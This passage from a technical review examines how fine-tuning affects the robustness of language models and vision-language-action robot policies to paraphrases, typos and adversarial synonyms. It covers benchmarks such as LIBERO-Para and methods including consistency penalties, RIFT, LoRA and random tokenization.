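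Halloran and colleagues' experiments also measured the effects of rounding. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers pre-trained on the same text, on the MMLU exam. Switching to a less precise number format changed Mamba's accuracy by an average of 0.10 points and Pythia's by 0.13. A second less precise format changed them by 0.48 and 0.41. Mamba had a clearer advantage in fine-tuning, where lower precision changed its results less than Pythia's. Neither test changed the wording of a question, so these results aren't evidence that Mamba handles typos or paraphrases better than a transformer.

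## When the fine-tuned model must act on instructions

The models discussed so far mostly labelled texts, and many learned from thousands of different sentences. Robots and game-playing programs often learn from far fewer. LIBERO-Goal, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, has only ten commands, such as "turn on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate". The training also doesn't directly measure language understanding. A policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, learns these tasks from recorded demonstrations, and the loss measures only how closely it reproduces the movements. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on completing the task.

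The policy only has to tell ten strings apart to do well in training. Six of the ten commands contain a word that appears in none of the others. "Turn", for example, occurs only in "turn on the stove", so a policy could treat it as a code for that task and then fail when someone asks it to switch the stove on. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) cites an extreme case from LIBERO, the larger benchmark that includes LIBERO-Goal, in which a policy with half a million weights received a task number instead of each command and still succeeded in 95.8% of attempts. A high score on the original commands is therefore no evidence of understanding, and rewording the commands is a much better test.

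### Early agents with a BERT encoder

Early results suggested that pre-training could solve this problem. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a simulated room to put one of three objects on a bed or a tray. Every training command followed one template, as in "Put a mug on the tray". A language encoder turned the command into features, and an LSTM combined these with the camera image to choose movements. The researchers then tested the agents on commands with both nouns replaced by synonyms ("Put a cup on the box") and on commands that people had typed in their own words. An agent acting at random would succeed 17% of the time.

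| Language encoder | Training commands | Both nouns replaced | Typed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors | 99% | 15% | 39% |
| Small transformer, no pre-training | 98% | 10% | 42% |
| BERT's word vectors, without context | 99% | 36% | 55% |
| Frozen BERT | 99% | 57% | 49% |
| Frozen BERT, trained attention layer, typos in training | 98% | 70% | 70% |

All five agents had learned the training commands almost perfectly, but only those with pre-trained features did well when both nouns changed. The best agent also carried out the typed commands as well as people did. People succeeded only 69% of the time because some commands were ambiguous or wrong.

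Hill and colleagues kept BERT frozen because they expected fine-tuning to overfit to the template. They didn't test this, but one of their results is consistent with it. Their best agent had an extra attention layer, trained with the rest of the policy, that combined words with images. When trained on commands without typos, an agent with this layer scored 47% on commands with both nouns replaced, 10 points below the agent that used frozen BERT alone.

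Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model-Based Paired Variational Autoencoders for Robotic Language Learning*, made the opposite choice and fine-tuned BERT. It replaced an LSTM that read commands for a simulated robot, which pushed, pulled or slid one of two coloured cubes. They reasoned that pre-trained BERT might give "push the blue object" and "push the red object" nearly the same features, but they didn't measure the features.

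The network with BERT had to read a command and reproduce its content in three words. It got 81% right for standard commands like "push blue slowly", and 80% for polite requests like "could you please push the blue cube slowly?" Five other wordings gave similar results. Filler words and word order therefore made little difference, but every wording kept the three words that mattered, and a network that only looked for those words would do as well. The LSTM version got 100% of the standard commands right. The researchers didn't run the movements the networks generated, so these figures measure how well the networks reproduced the text, not whether they performed the task.

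### Semantic degeneration in text games

*On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders. The agents played games in which the player reads a description of a scene and picks an action from a list. Some games involved tidying a house, and another was the adventure game *Zork 1*.

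For a description o and an action a, the agent predicts Q(o, a), the total reward it can expect from then on. After each move, training reduces

(r + γ × max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a))²

where r is the reward just received, o′ is the next description, the maximum is over the next available actions a′, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent predicted 2, received a reward of 5, and now predicts 4 for its best next action. With γ = 0.9, the target is 5 + 3.6 = 8.6, so the prediction was too low by 6.6. In the fine-tuned version, the update that corrects this error also changes the language encoder. Nothing in the loss preserves what the words mean outside the game.

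In *Zork 1*, "bloody axe" and "kitchen" appear close together early in the game, in a situation that earns a reward. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa's vector for "bloody axe" had moved towards "kitchen", and its vectors for "egg" and "nest" had moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. Gruppi and colleagues call this semantic degeneration.

The fine-tuned agents also reached substantially lower scores in training than agents with frozen encoders. The researchers then had a language model paraphrase the descriptions, or replaced words with synonyms and broader terms. The frozen RoBERTa agent kept its score on both versions of *Zork 1*, while the fine-tuned one did worse. An agent that turned each text into a random vector had learned the original game but couldn't score at all on the reworded one.

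Freezing didn't protect every model equally. When tidying games used unfamiliar vocabulary, the normalised score of a frozen ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, barely changed (0.66 to 0.65), but that of a frozen RoBERTa fell from 0.70 to 0.53.

The loss of word meanings may not be the main reason the fine-tuned agents did badly, since they were already worse on the original text. Gruppi and colleagues also point out that while the encoder keeps changing, the rest of the network receives different vectors for the same description from one episode to the next. Their evidence for the drift is a two-dimensional map of the word vectors, which can't preserve all the distances between them. Freezing the encoder after fine-tuning and training a new task head on it could separate the two explanations. If the meanings were gone, the new agent should still do badly.

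Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities well in models without a new task head. But the text-game agents had a new head, so training could have distorted their encoders' features in the way Kumar and colleagues describe.

### LIBERO-Para and the cost of a synonym

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A backbone pre-trained on images and text processes the camera images and the command. A task head, which is a larger module here, then turns the backbone's features into movements. Developers fine-tune the policy on demonstrations.

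LIBERO-Goal suits language tests because its tasks have different goals but the same objects and layout (*When Does Language Matter?*, 2026). Only the command tells the robot what to do. The standard test uses the same commands as the training data, so for *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,092 new versions of the ten commands and left everything else unchanged. Some versions reword the action ("Go to the stove and turn it on"), some reword the object ("Turn on the cooktop"), and most do both. Some also express the action indirectly, as in "The stove is still off".

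The table gives success rates for seven policies. The last two columns divide the reworded commands by whether they kept the object's usual name.

| Policy | Original commands | Reworded | Object name kept | Object name changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 89.4% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 88.5% | 56.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% | 64.7% | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four times as many tasks | 96.1% | 63.7% | 90.4% | 39.4% |
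| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 80.2% | 46.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 66.2% | 29.1% |
| π0.5, frozen backbone | 78.6% | 39.1% | 50.0% | 30.2% |

Changing the object's name lowered success the most. Kim and colleagues suggest that the verb matters less because a stove allows few actions, so a policy can often get the action right without it. The training data also tend to use a single name for each object. Indirect wording lowered success too, from an average of 82.7% when the action wording stayed the same to about 48% for questions and hints. Even a person might not reach 100%, because some of the new commands are vague. "Container", for example, could mean the bowl or the wine bottle.

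Neither a larger model nor more training tasks helped much. OpenVLA-OFT has 7.5 billion weights and did only slightly better than X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks made almost no difference, perhaps because the extra tasks didn't provide new wordings for the old ones.

Kim and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on so few demonstrations damages the pre-trained knowledge of language, but their comparison of the two π0.5 versions doesn't support this. When they froze the backbone and trained only the task head, the policy kept 50% of its original success rate on reworded commands, compared with 73% after full fine-tuning. The frozen version had also learned the original tasks less well, so full fine-tuning may still do some damage, but the results show no sign that freezing protects a robot policy from rewording.

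To give more credit for difficult rewordings, Kim and colleagues introduced a score called PRIDE. It uses the distance between each new command and the original:

distance = 1 − (word similarity + structural similarity) / 2

Word similarity compares the vectors of the content words, and structural similarity compares the grammatical trees. PRIDE is the total distance of the successful commands as a percentage of the total distance of all commands. If a robot succeeds at distance 0.1 and fails at 0.4, its success rate is 50% but its PRIDE is 20. VLA-Adapter scored 36.1, about 10 points below its success rate, so its successes tended to be on the easier rewordings.

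The researchers also compared the path of the robot's arm in each failed attempt with its average path in successful ones. In 80% to 96% of failures, depending on the policy, the arm's path was farther from that average than in any successful attempt. The robots had mostly moved as if doing a different task, and only occasionally tried the right one and failed. We can't tell from this whether the backbone misread the command or the task head mishandled a correct reading.

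#### Single words in π0 and π0.5

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that changing one phrase can determine whether a robot succeeds. On a stove task, π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". A copy of its predecessor, π0, had been fine-tuned with reworded commands, yet its success rate still rose 44 percentage points when "Pepsi" was changed to "pepsi". This suggests that performance depends on the exact tokens as well as the meaning.

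They also compared tasks that were in π0.5's fine-tuning data with tasks that weren't. On the fine-tuned tasks, convoluted wording lowered success from 97% to 47%. On the others, success was 52% with the original commands and 48% with the convoluted ones. The pattern was the same for pairs of phrases that differed by one edit. Success rates differed significantly in 44% of pairs for fine-tuned tasks and 5% of pairs for the other tasks. The test would flag up to about 5% of pairs by chance, so there is no clear sign of sensitivity to wording outside the fine-tuning data.

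π0.5 may simply have paid little attention to the wording of unfamiliar commands, so this result may not show that fine-tuning makes a policy fragile. Watts and Cui cite an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, on which policies did as well with nonsensical commands as with paraphrases because they repeated memorised movements, so their robustness to wording would not help someone who wanted the robot to do something else.

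### Replacing one internal feature

Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for the point at which a reworded command goes wrong. They mainly studied VLA-Adapter, whose success rate fell from 98.2% to 46.8% on LIBERO-Para in their tests. Its language backbone, a version of Qwen, is fine-tuned very little, and most of the robot-specific learning happens in a new task head. Damage to the pre-trained weights therefore can't explain much of the drop. SmolVLA is even stronger evidence, because its text network stays frozen during training and its success rate still fell from 72% to 4.5%.

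They first checked whether the robot's movements still reflected the right task:

1. They gave the policy a reworded command and saved the movements it planned.
2. With the same camera image and robot position, they gave it each of the ten original commands.
3. They checked which of those ten sets of movements was closest to the one for the reworded command.

The closest match was the right task in 67.5% of cases with VLA-Adapter, 51.6% with SmolVLA and 94.1% with π0.5, compared with 10% for guessing. The policies had therefore kept a good deal of information about the task. But movements can be closest to the right task and still miss the object, as with SmolVLA, which succeeded 4.5% of the time.

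Yin and Zhang then ran VLA-Adapter on a reworded command and on its original under identical conditions. They replaced the reworded command's language feature with the original's just before the last block of the task head, and changed nothing else. This replacement removed 96.8% of the difference between the two sets of planned movements and raised success from 60% to 96%.

The replacement shows that the rest of the policy was working. Given the right language feature, it could complete nearly every task, so the problem was in how the reworded command's feature differed from the original's. Yin and Zhang also conclude that the correct task information had survived in the backbone. The replacement alone can't prove that, because the new feature supplies the correct information itself and would work even if the reworded command's feature had contained nothing useful.

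A second experiment is better evidence of unused knowledge. The researchers used eight of the ten tasks to find 32 directions in feature space that separated original commands from reworded ones, then removed those directions from the features of the other two tasks. Removing them adds no information about which task is right, yet it nearly halved the gap between the movements for original and reworded commands, from 0.436 to 0.228. Removing 32 random directions left the gap at 0.439. Success rose from 55% (11 of 20) to 90% (18 of 20). The size of the improvement is uncertain with so few trials, but what remained of the features must have identified the task well enough for the robot to act.

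A policy can have this information and still fail. Suppose "turn on the stove" gives the language feature (2, 1, 0) and "switch on the cooktop" gives (2, 1, 3). The first two numbers identify the task, and the third reflects the unusual wording. In the demonstrations, the third number is always 0, so training never adjusts its weight. If that weight started at 0.4, the new wording adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the movement, which may send the arm to the wrong place. Setting the third number to 0 corrects the movement without adding any information about the task.

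The camera image seems to make the problem worse. VLA-Adapter's backbone processes the command together with the current image. When Yin and Zhang replaced that image with a fixed dummy but left the policy's main view of the scene intact, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%.

The other two policies had no single point where a replacement could fix the movements. Replacing the features at the best layer removed only 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5. So the evidence that a policy keeps knowledge it doesn't use is strong for VLA-Adapter and more indirect for the other two.

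### Separating language from control

If the task head reacts to irrelevant changes in the language features, one remedy is to give it features that change less. Yin and Zhang's method, GSR, adds a frozen T5 encoder that processes the command without the image, and trains a new task head to use the encoder's features. When GSR is applied to VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA, the original backbone always receives the sentence "perform the task" instead of the real command. π0.5 already handled rewording fairly well, so its backbone still receives the real command.

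Yin and Zhang also built ParaVLA, a small policy that processes the command and the image in separate networks and combines them only in the task head. The table gives their results and those for CoBoVLA, a policy by Arora and colleagues.

| Policy | Original commands | LIBERO-Para | Trained on reworded commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.8% | No |
| VLA-Adapter with GSR | 98.0% | 70.9% | No |
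| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 4.5% | No |
| SmolVLA with GSR | 78.0% | 49.1% | No |
| π0.5 | 93.0% | 73.6% | No |
| π0.5 with GSR | 91.0% | 75.6% | No |
| ParaVLA | 92.0% | 72.5% | No |
| CoBoVLA | 91.4% | 81.1% | Yes |

GSR greatly improved the two weaker policies and slightly improved π0.5. Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter without removing the command from the old backbone hardly helped (47.3% success), because the task head still relied on the old backbone's less robust features. When the researchers gave the two encoders different commands, a wrong command in the old backbone cut success to 5.1%, while a wrong one in T5 cut it only to 44.0%.

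It's less certain that T5 itself makes the difference. Yin and Zhang report that VLA-Adapter scored 46.82% with T5, with a Qwen model in its place, and with extra weights but no added language model. It would be a remarkable coincidence if three separately trained policies succeeded the same number of times in 4,092 attempts.

ParaVLA scored 91% on one hand-written paraphrase per task, a point below its result on the original commands. But it lost about 20 points on the full LIBERO-Para, so the near-perfect robustness applies only to the easier test. Yin and Zhang also found that a larger image network didn't improve ParaVLA the way larger backbones usually improve VLAs. Their test on a real robot had only six tasks. VLA-Adapter failed at all of them with both the original and new wording, while the GSR version succeeded in 50% of attempts with the original and 40% with the new.

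#### Discrete codes

CoBoVLA separates language from control more strictly, because only its text encoder receives the words of the command. The encoder turns the command into six codes, each from a learned list of 32. A planner combines these codes with the camera images to choose a sequence of motions, and a third network carries out the motions.

Small changes in wording disappear when the encoder picks the nearest code. If the possible codes are 0 and 1, a command at 0.2 becomes 0, the same as the original at 0. But a command at 0.6 becomes 1, and the robot may do something else. For example, when "sideboard" replaced "cabinet" in "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", the encoder gave 32 of 34 commands the codes for "put the bowl on the plate". The encoder chose the right codes for 84.5% of LIBERO-Para commands. The robot succeeded on 91.0% of those commands and 27.2% of the rest.

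Arora and colleagues trained the text encoder on about 27,000 rewordings generated by a large language model, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others in the table. They removed rewordings that exactly matched those in LIBERO-Para but may have left close matches. Kim and colleagues avoided this kind of training because they feared such overlap.

Extra wordings alone don't explain the result, though. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA on the same rewordings, training only a small set of added weights. On a sample of 200 LIBERO-Para commands, its success rate rose from 8% to 36.5%, compared with 78.5% for CoBoVLA. Its success rate on the original commands fell from 83% to 67%. If SmolVLA had only needed to learn that different wordings can describe the same task, the fine-tuning would probably have helped more.

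They also point out a simpler method, which they didn't test. Since LIBERO-Para has only ten underlying commands, a program could match each reworded instruction to the original command closest in meaning and pass that command to an existing policy. This might score well on the benchmark without helping a robot that has to handle new tasks.

#### Rewriting the command

Watts and Cui leave the policy unchanged and rewrite the command before the robot moves. They tested many phrasings in simulation and had a large language model summarise the results as 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Another model then uses the rules to rewrite each new command.

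On 12 tasks that weren't used to derive the rules, the best set of rules raised π0's success rate from about 25% by 4 to 7 percentage points, a relative gain of 16% to 27%. Rewriting instructions without the rules achieved much of this gain on ordinary requests, but not on convoluted ones. For π0.5, rules derived from its own test results raised success on fine-tuned tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% and made no difference on other tasks. The method rewords instructions to suit the policy, which remains sensitive to wording. Both tests were in simulation.

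### Whether benchmarks agree on the most robust policy

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared six robot policies on two language tests, LIBERO-Para and the language part of the broader benchmark *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). With the original commands, the policies' average scores on LIBERO were nearly equal, between 96.5% and 98.1%.

| Policy | LIBERO-Plus, language | Rank | LIBERO-Para | Rank |
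|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 91.1% | 1 | 82.2% | 1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 89.07% | 2 | 70.5% | 5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.02% | 3 | 75.7% | 2 |
| π0.5 | 86.0% | 4 | 71.3% | 4 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 83.9% | 5 | 74.3% | 3 |
| FastWAM | 67.0% | 6 | 51.2% | 6 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n³ − n). The differences for the six policies are 0, 3, 1, 0, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/210 = 0.60. But Cosmos Policy and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are only 0.05 points apart on LIBERO-Plus, and if they changed places the correlation would be 0.77. The same policies rank first and last on both tests, but these results don't establish the order of the policies in between. Wang and colleagues consider only their evaluations of π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM, three of the six, fully faithful to the official procedures.

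The two tests may measure different things. LIBERO-Para uses only tasks in which the scene gives no clue to the goal. When the scene does give one, a policy can ignore a reworded command and still succeed. According to Watts and Cui, Fei and colleagues found that much of the apparent robustness to language on LIBERO-Plus came from policies ignoring the command.

Results also depend on the software version. Arora and colleagues found that some versions of LIBERO give the policy a slightly different wording for five of the ten LIBERO-Goal commands. On those five tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts with the standard wording and 11 of 50 with the altered wording.

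## Fine-tuning methods that preserve robustness

Separating language from control helped robot policies handle new wordings, but it requires a redesigned network. Most other methods keep the network's design and change the fine-tuning by adding a penalty to the loss, limiting how the weights can change, or varying the training text.

### Making predictions agree

If a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same text, the most direct repair is to penalise the difference. For each training text x, researchers make a variant x′ with the same meaning and minimise

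task loss + λ × divergence between the outputs for x and x′

Suppose a model gives the cheese pair probabilities of 0.7 for neutral (the right label), 0.2 for entailment and 0.1 for contradiction. With a typo, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The task loss on the original is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and the KL divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.1) ≈ 0.21

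With λ = 1, the total is 0.57. Training can lower it by making the model more confident in "neutral" or by bringing the two outputs closer together.

The divergence is zero whenever the outputs match, even if both are useless. A model that always gives each label a probability of one third has a task loss of 1.10 and no divergence, so its total is 1.10 for any λ. That is worse than the first model's total of 0.57, but with λ = 10 the first model's total rises to 2.44, and the useless model has the lower loss. This can happen in practice. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), training for consistency alone made a model give every question the same answer, so the researchers added a task loss.

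Even with a task loss, the penalty may have no measurable effect. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added it to the training of a classifier that sorts user requests by intent, using variants with swapped, deleted or repeated words. Consistency went from 89.4% to 89.0% and accuracy from 91.6% to 90.9%, and both changes were within the noise. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's ordinary training, which already grouped requests with the same intent closely together and left the penalty little to improve.

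*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared several ways of training four language models on multiple wordings of each instruction. Simply mixing the wordings into the training data raised average accuracy the most. A consistency penalty also improved accuracy but didn't reliably reduce how much the result for a given question varied with the wording. The penalty made outputs agree across wordings on data like the training data, but this agreement didn't carry over to the test data.

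Sadrieh traced part of the problem to the updates themselves. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings of the same examples pushed in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these pushes, which cancelled about a fifth of their overall size. One of Sadrieh's two remedies, Prompt-TIES, works as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each wording and set its smallest entries to zero.
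2. For each weight, add up the remaining pushes to find which direction is stronger overall.
3. Average only the pushes in that direction.

If three wordings push a weight by +4, +2 and −3, the ordinary average is +1. The sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES ignores the −3 and moves the weight by +3, the average of the other two. In models where all the weights could change, Sadrieh's two methods nearly halved the variation between wordings with little loss of average accuracy. They need more memory because the computer has to hold one gradient for each wording instead of one in total.

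### Staying close to the pre-trained model

Random variants rarely fool a model, so adversarial training searches for the variant that changes the model's output most and uses it as x′. Dong and colleagues applied this to synonyms, with λ = 10 for film reviews and 5 for NLI. They found that it moved the weights further from their pre-trained values, and that the distance grew with λ. They thought this made the model forget useful features, so they added a term that rewards keeping them.

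Their method, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained model. For a batch of texts that share a label, the fine-tuned model's features for the altered version of text i have to identify the frozen model's features for the original text i. The added loss is

−ln( e^f(sᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^f(sᵢ, tⱼ) )

where sᵢ is the fine-tuned model's features, tⱼ is the frozen model's features for text j, and f is a learned measure of similarity. If the correct match scores 2 and two other texts score 1 and 0, the loss is about 0.41. It falls as the correct match stands out more. The fine-tuned features can therefore change a good deal, as long as they still carry the information that distinguishes one text from another.

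The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews. The last two columns are for two programs that search for damaging synonyms.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean | Search 1 | Search 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial | 74.6% or 78.1% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial, with a penalty for moving the weights | 76.6% | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from adversarial training. RIFT adds about two points, and on NLI it adds between one and two. The penalty on weight changes helped against one search and hurt against the other, which fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that distance in weights is a poor guide to forgetting. Without adversarial training, adding a term of this kind improved RoBERTa's clean accuracy on film reviews by only about 0.3 points. Forgetting therefore seems to explain little of the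 fragility that ordinary fine-tuning leaves. (Dong and colleagues give two clean scores for the adversarial baseline. The higher one is more plausible, since a search for damaging edits shouldn't raise accuracy.)

The cost is almost 15 points of clean accuracy. If a share a of the reviews came from an attacker using the first search, RIFT would be more accurate overall only when

39.1a > 14.8(1 − a)

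which requires a to be above about 27%. Few services face that many attacks. The trade is much better for RoBERTa on NLI, where RIFT lost 3.4 points on clean text and gained 60.7 under the second search, so it comes out ahead once about 5% of inputs are attacks. All these tests used synonyms, the same kind of change as in training, and say nothing about typos or new sentence structures.

Training on fewer adversarial examples reduces clean accuracy less but may also improve robustness less. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) made adversarial examples 10% of BERT's training data on three tasks that involve detecting biased text. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.3 points. After training, the success rate of an attack that searches for synonyms to change the model's prediction fell by 3.9 and 0.9 points on two tasks and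 rose by 3.3 points on the third.

#### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the update instead of penalising it. It freezes a pre-trained weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BAᵀ

A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 weights. If A and B have eight columns each, together they have 12,288, about 2% as many.

LoRA keeps a model closer to its starting point than full fine-tuning does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that, in one set of reinforcement learning runs, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far and left the input and output layers unchanged. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA also changes a model's output probabilities less in instruction tuning.

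Fine-tuning with LoRA needn't reduce accuracy on the new task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained an encoder to recognise unsafe prompts 15 times with each method. With a learning rate chosen separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. Choosing the rate had raised LoRA's score by 1.9 points, so a comparison at poorly chosen rates could easily make either method look better.

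It's much less clear that LoRA makes models robust. Turbal and colleagues used it only for their largest models, and got mixed results. Their closest comparison is between GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned with LoRA, and GPT-2 Large, fully fine-tuned. Synonym swaps chosen to mislead the models turned an average of 49% of XL's correct answers into wrong ones, and 44% of Large's. XL is twice as big, so the comparison doesn't show that LoRA makes models less robust, but it gives no evidence that LoRA protects them. However, *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) cites a 2025 thesis in which More found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning to noisy and adversarial text.

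Keeping features close to their pre-trained values may not make a model more robust. Head-first training also keeps them close, but it hardly changed RoBERTa's accuracy on unfamiliar text in Tomihari and Sato's experiments. A small update can be enough for a model to learn a shortcut that causes errors.

#### Protecting the parts of an answer

A consistency penalty on a long answer can miss the most serious changes. If a summary keeps nine sentences and gets a dose wrong in the tenth, its average similarity to the original summary is still high. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, address this with a method for LoRA-tuned models that compares summaries piece by piece. For each article, the method

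1. runs the model on the original and on an altered version, with the same reference summary as the text to be produced,
2. splits the summary at punctuation marks and averages the features within each segment,
3. matches the segments from the two runs so that the total difference is as small as possible, and
4. calculates a drift d for each segment, based on 1 minus the cosine similarity of the matched features.

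The training loss is

task loss + λ₁ × (average drift + (1/β) × ln Σ e^(βd)) + λ₂ × size of the LoRA update

The logarithmic term is close to the largest drift when β is large. For example, if three segments have drifts of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5, the average is 0.2, but the logarithmic term with β = 10 is about 0.50. The segment with the largest drift therefore accounts for most of the penalty.

Li and colleagues compared this method with SMART, an older method that penalises differences over the whole output. When the language model BART summarised news articles, typos, synonyms and paraphrases changed the summary score by an average of 0.3% under the new method and 0.7% under SMART. Li and colleagues report an 81% improvement, but their figures for the three kinds of edit imply about 60%. Both changes in score are tiny, and the summaries' meaning was slightly less stable under the new method.

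The results on unfamiliar data are more encouraging. Li and colleagues trained BART on news and tested it on biomedical articles. The new method scored 0.19 on a combined measure of instability, where lower is better, and SMART scored 0.33. But 80% of this measure is the difference in meaning between the summaries of the original and altered articles, so a model could do well by writing similar but poor summaries of both. The researchers report no scores for the summaries of unaltered articles, so this remains possible. They also didn't test the segment penalty and the limit on LoRA's size separately, so either could explain the gain.

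### Preparing a model for typos

Some adversarial methods add noise directly to the token vectors instead of searching for words. Cohen and colleagues compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to those vectors and add ε × sign(g), which moves every number in them by 0.0001 in the direction that raises the loss. They then train LoRA on the resulting vectors.

This noise is a poor stand-in for a typo, which usually moves the vectors much further. Cohen and colleagues therefore also trained on real character edits. For each sentence, their program considers every possible single-character edit z and picks the one with the largest value of

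g · (E(z) − E(x))

where E gives the token vectors. This estimates how much each edit would raise the loss without running the model on all of them.

They tested both versions on 1,000 training examples of a task in which DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, names the relation between two words.

| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
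| With vector noise | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| With character edits as well | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

Vector noise made no real difference. Character edits gained four to six points without a loss on clean text, but the model still lost 17 to 27 points when the text contained a typo. The Bangla study likewise found that noisy training text helped mostly against the same kind of noise.

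Cohen and colleagues also report that vector noise helps LoRA far more than it helps full fine-tuning. On a small set of banking requests, it raised accuracy on text with altered words by 17 to 19 points for LoRA and by less than one point for full fine-tuning. But LoRA's accuracy on clean text rose even more, by 23.6 points, so the gap between clean and altered text widened. The noise seems mainly to have helped an undertrained model learn the task, which is useful when data are scarce but isn't the same as making it robust. The method requires an extra forward and backward pass for each batch.

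#### Random tokenization

A typo changes both the letters of a word and the way the tokenizer splits it. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals only with the splitting. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, although its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, the vocabulary may contain "revolution" as well as the pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". A model trained only on the standard split has rarely processed the word in pieces.

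The simplest version of random tokenization picks a token at random, replaces it with two tokens that together spell the same text, and repeats this a set number of times. This makes some divisions more likely than others and some impossible. For example, "revolution" can't become "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token, because the first split would have to produce one of them. Steger and colleagues therefore also sampled evenly from all divisions with a given number of splits.

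One study used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama model with a billion weights on questions about the spelling of words, such as which of four is the shortest. After standard training, the model scored 94.0%, but only 64.2% when the test questions were divided into tokens at random. When random splits were added to the training text, half as many as it had tokens, the model scored 94.8% and lost only 0.5 points on randomly divided questions. A program that searched for the most harmful division cut the standard model's accuracy to 6.1%, but a model trained on evenly sampled divisions still scored 69.6%. These methods require no extra computation after training.

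These questions depend on letters, so they are unusually sensitive to how words are split. Splitting words at random lowers accuracy less on more ordinary questions, so fine-tuning has less to recover. Without fine-tuning, a Llama model with 8 billion weights dropped from 81.4% to 79.5% on questions about everyday physical tasks when the words were split at random, and from 78.1% to 71.3% on school science questions.

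It matters more whether the training helps with real spelling mistakes, which Steger and colleagues tested only on a model with 50 million weights, pre-trained with random tokenization. Accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on questions with keyboard typos and from 35% to 50% on historical spellings, but fell from 59% to 41% on contractions and from 54% to 46% on similar words. Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Judging by the percentages, each category probably had only about 40 questions, so the gain on keyboard typos may be five questions. Fine-tuning a larger model this way might work better, but Steger and colleagues didn't test that on typos.

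### Removing shortcuts

These methods do not directly address shortcuts. Two wordings of a sentence often contain the same cue, so a model that relies on it can give the same wrong answer to both. To prevent this, the training data have to make the cue less useful.

One way to make a fine-tuned model more robust is to add counterexamples to its training data, as McCoy and colleagues did with pairs from the HANS templates. Min and colleagues instead made theirs by swapping the subjects and objects of MNLI sentences. This raised BERT's accuracy on a test of word order from 28% to 73% without lowering its MNLI score. BERT also improved on some sentence structures that weren't in the added examples, probably because it had already learned the grammar in pre-training. This is among the best evidence that adding counterexamples can help with more than the structures they contain.

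Reweighting uses the counterexamples already in the data. In the earlier example of 970 entailments and 30 counterexamples, the two groups have equal weight if each counterexample counts 970/30 ≈ 32.3 times as much in the loss. At the start of training, the pushes then become:

| Weighting | Push on overlap | Push on structure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each pair | 485 − 15 = 470 | 485 + 15 = 500 |
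| Equal weight for each group | 485 − 485 = 0 | 485 + 485 = 970 |

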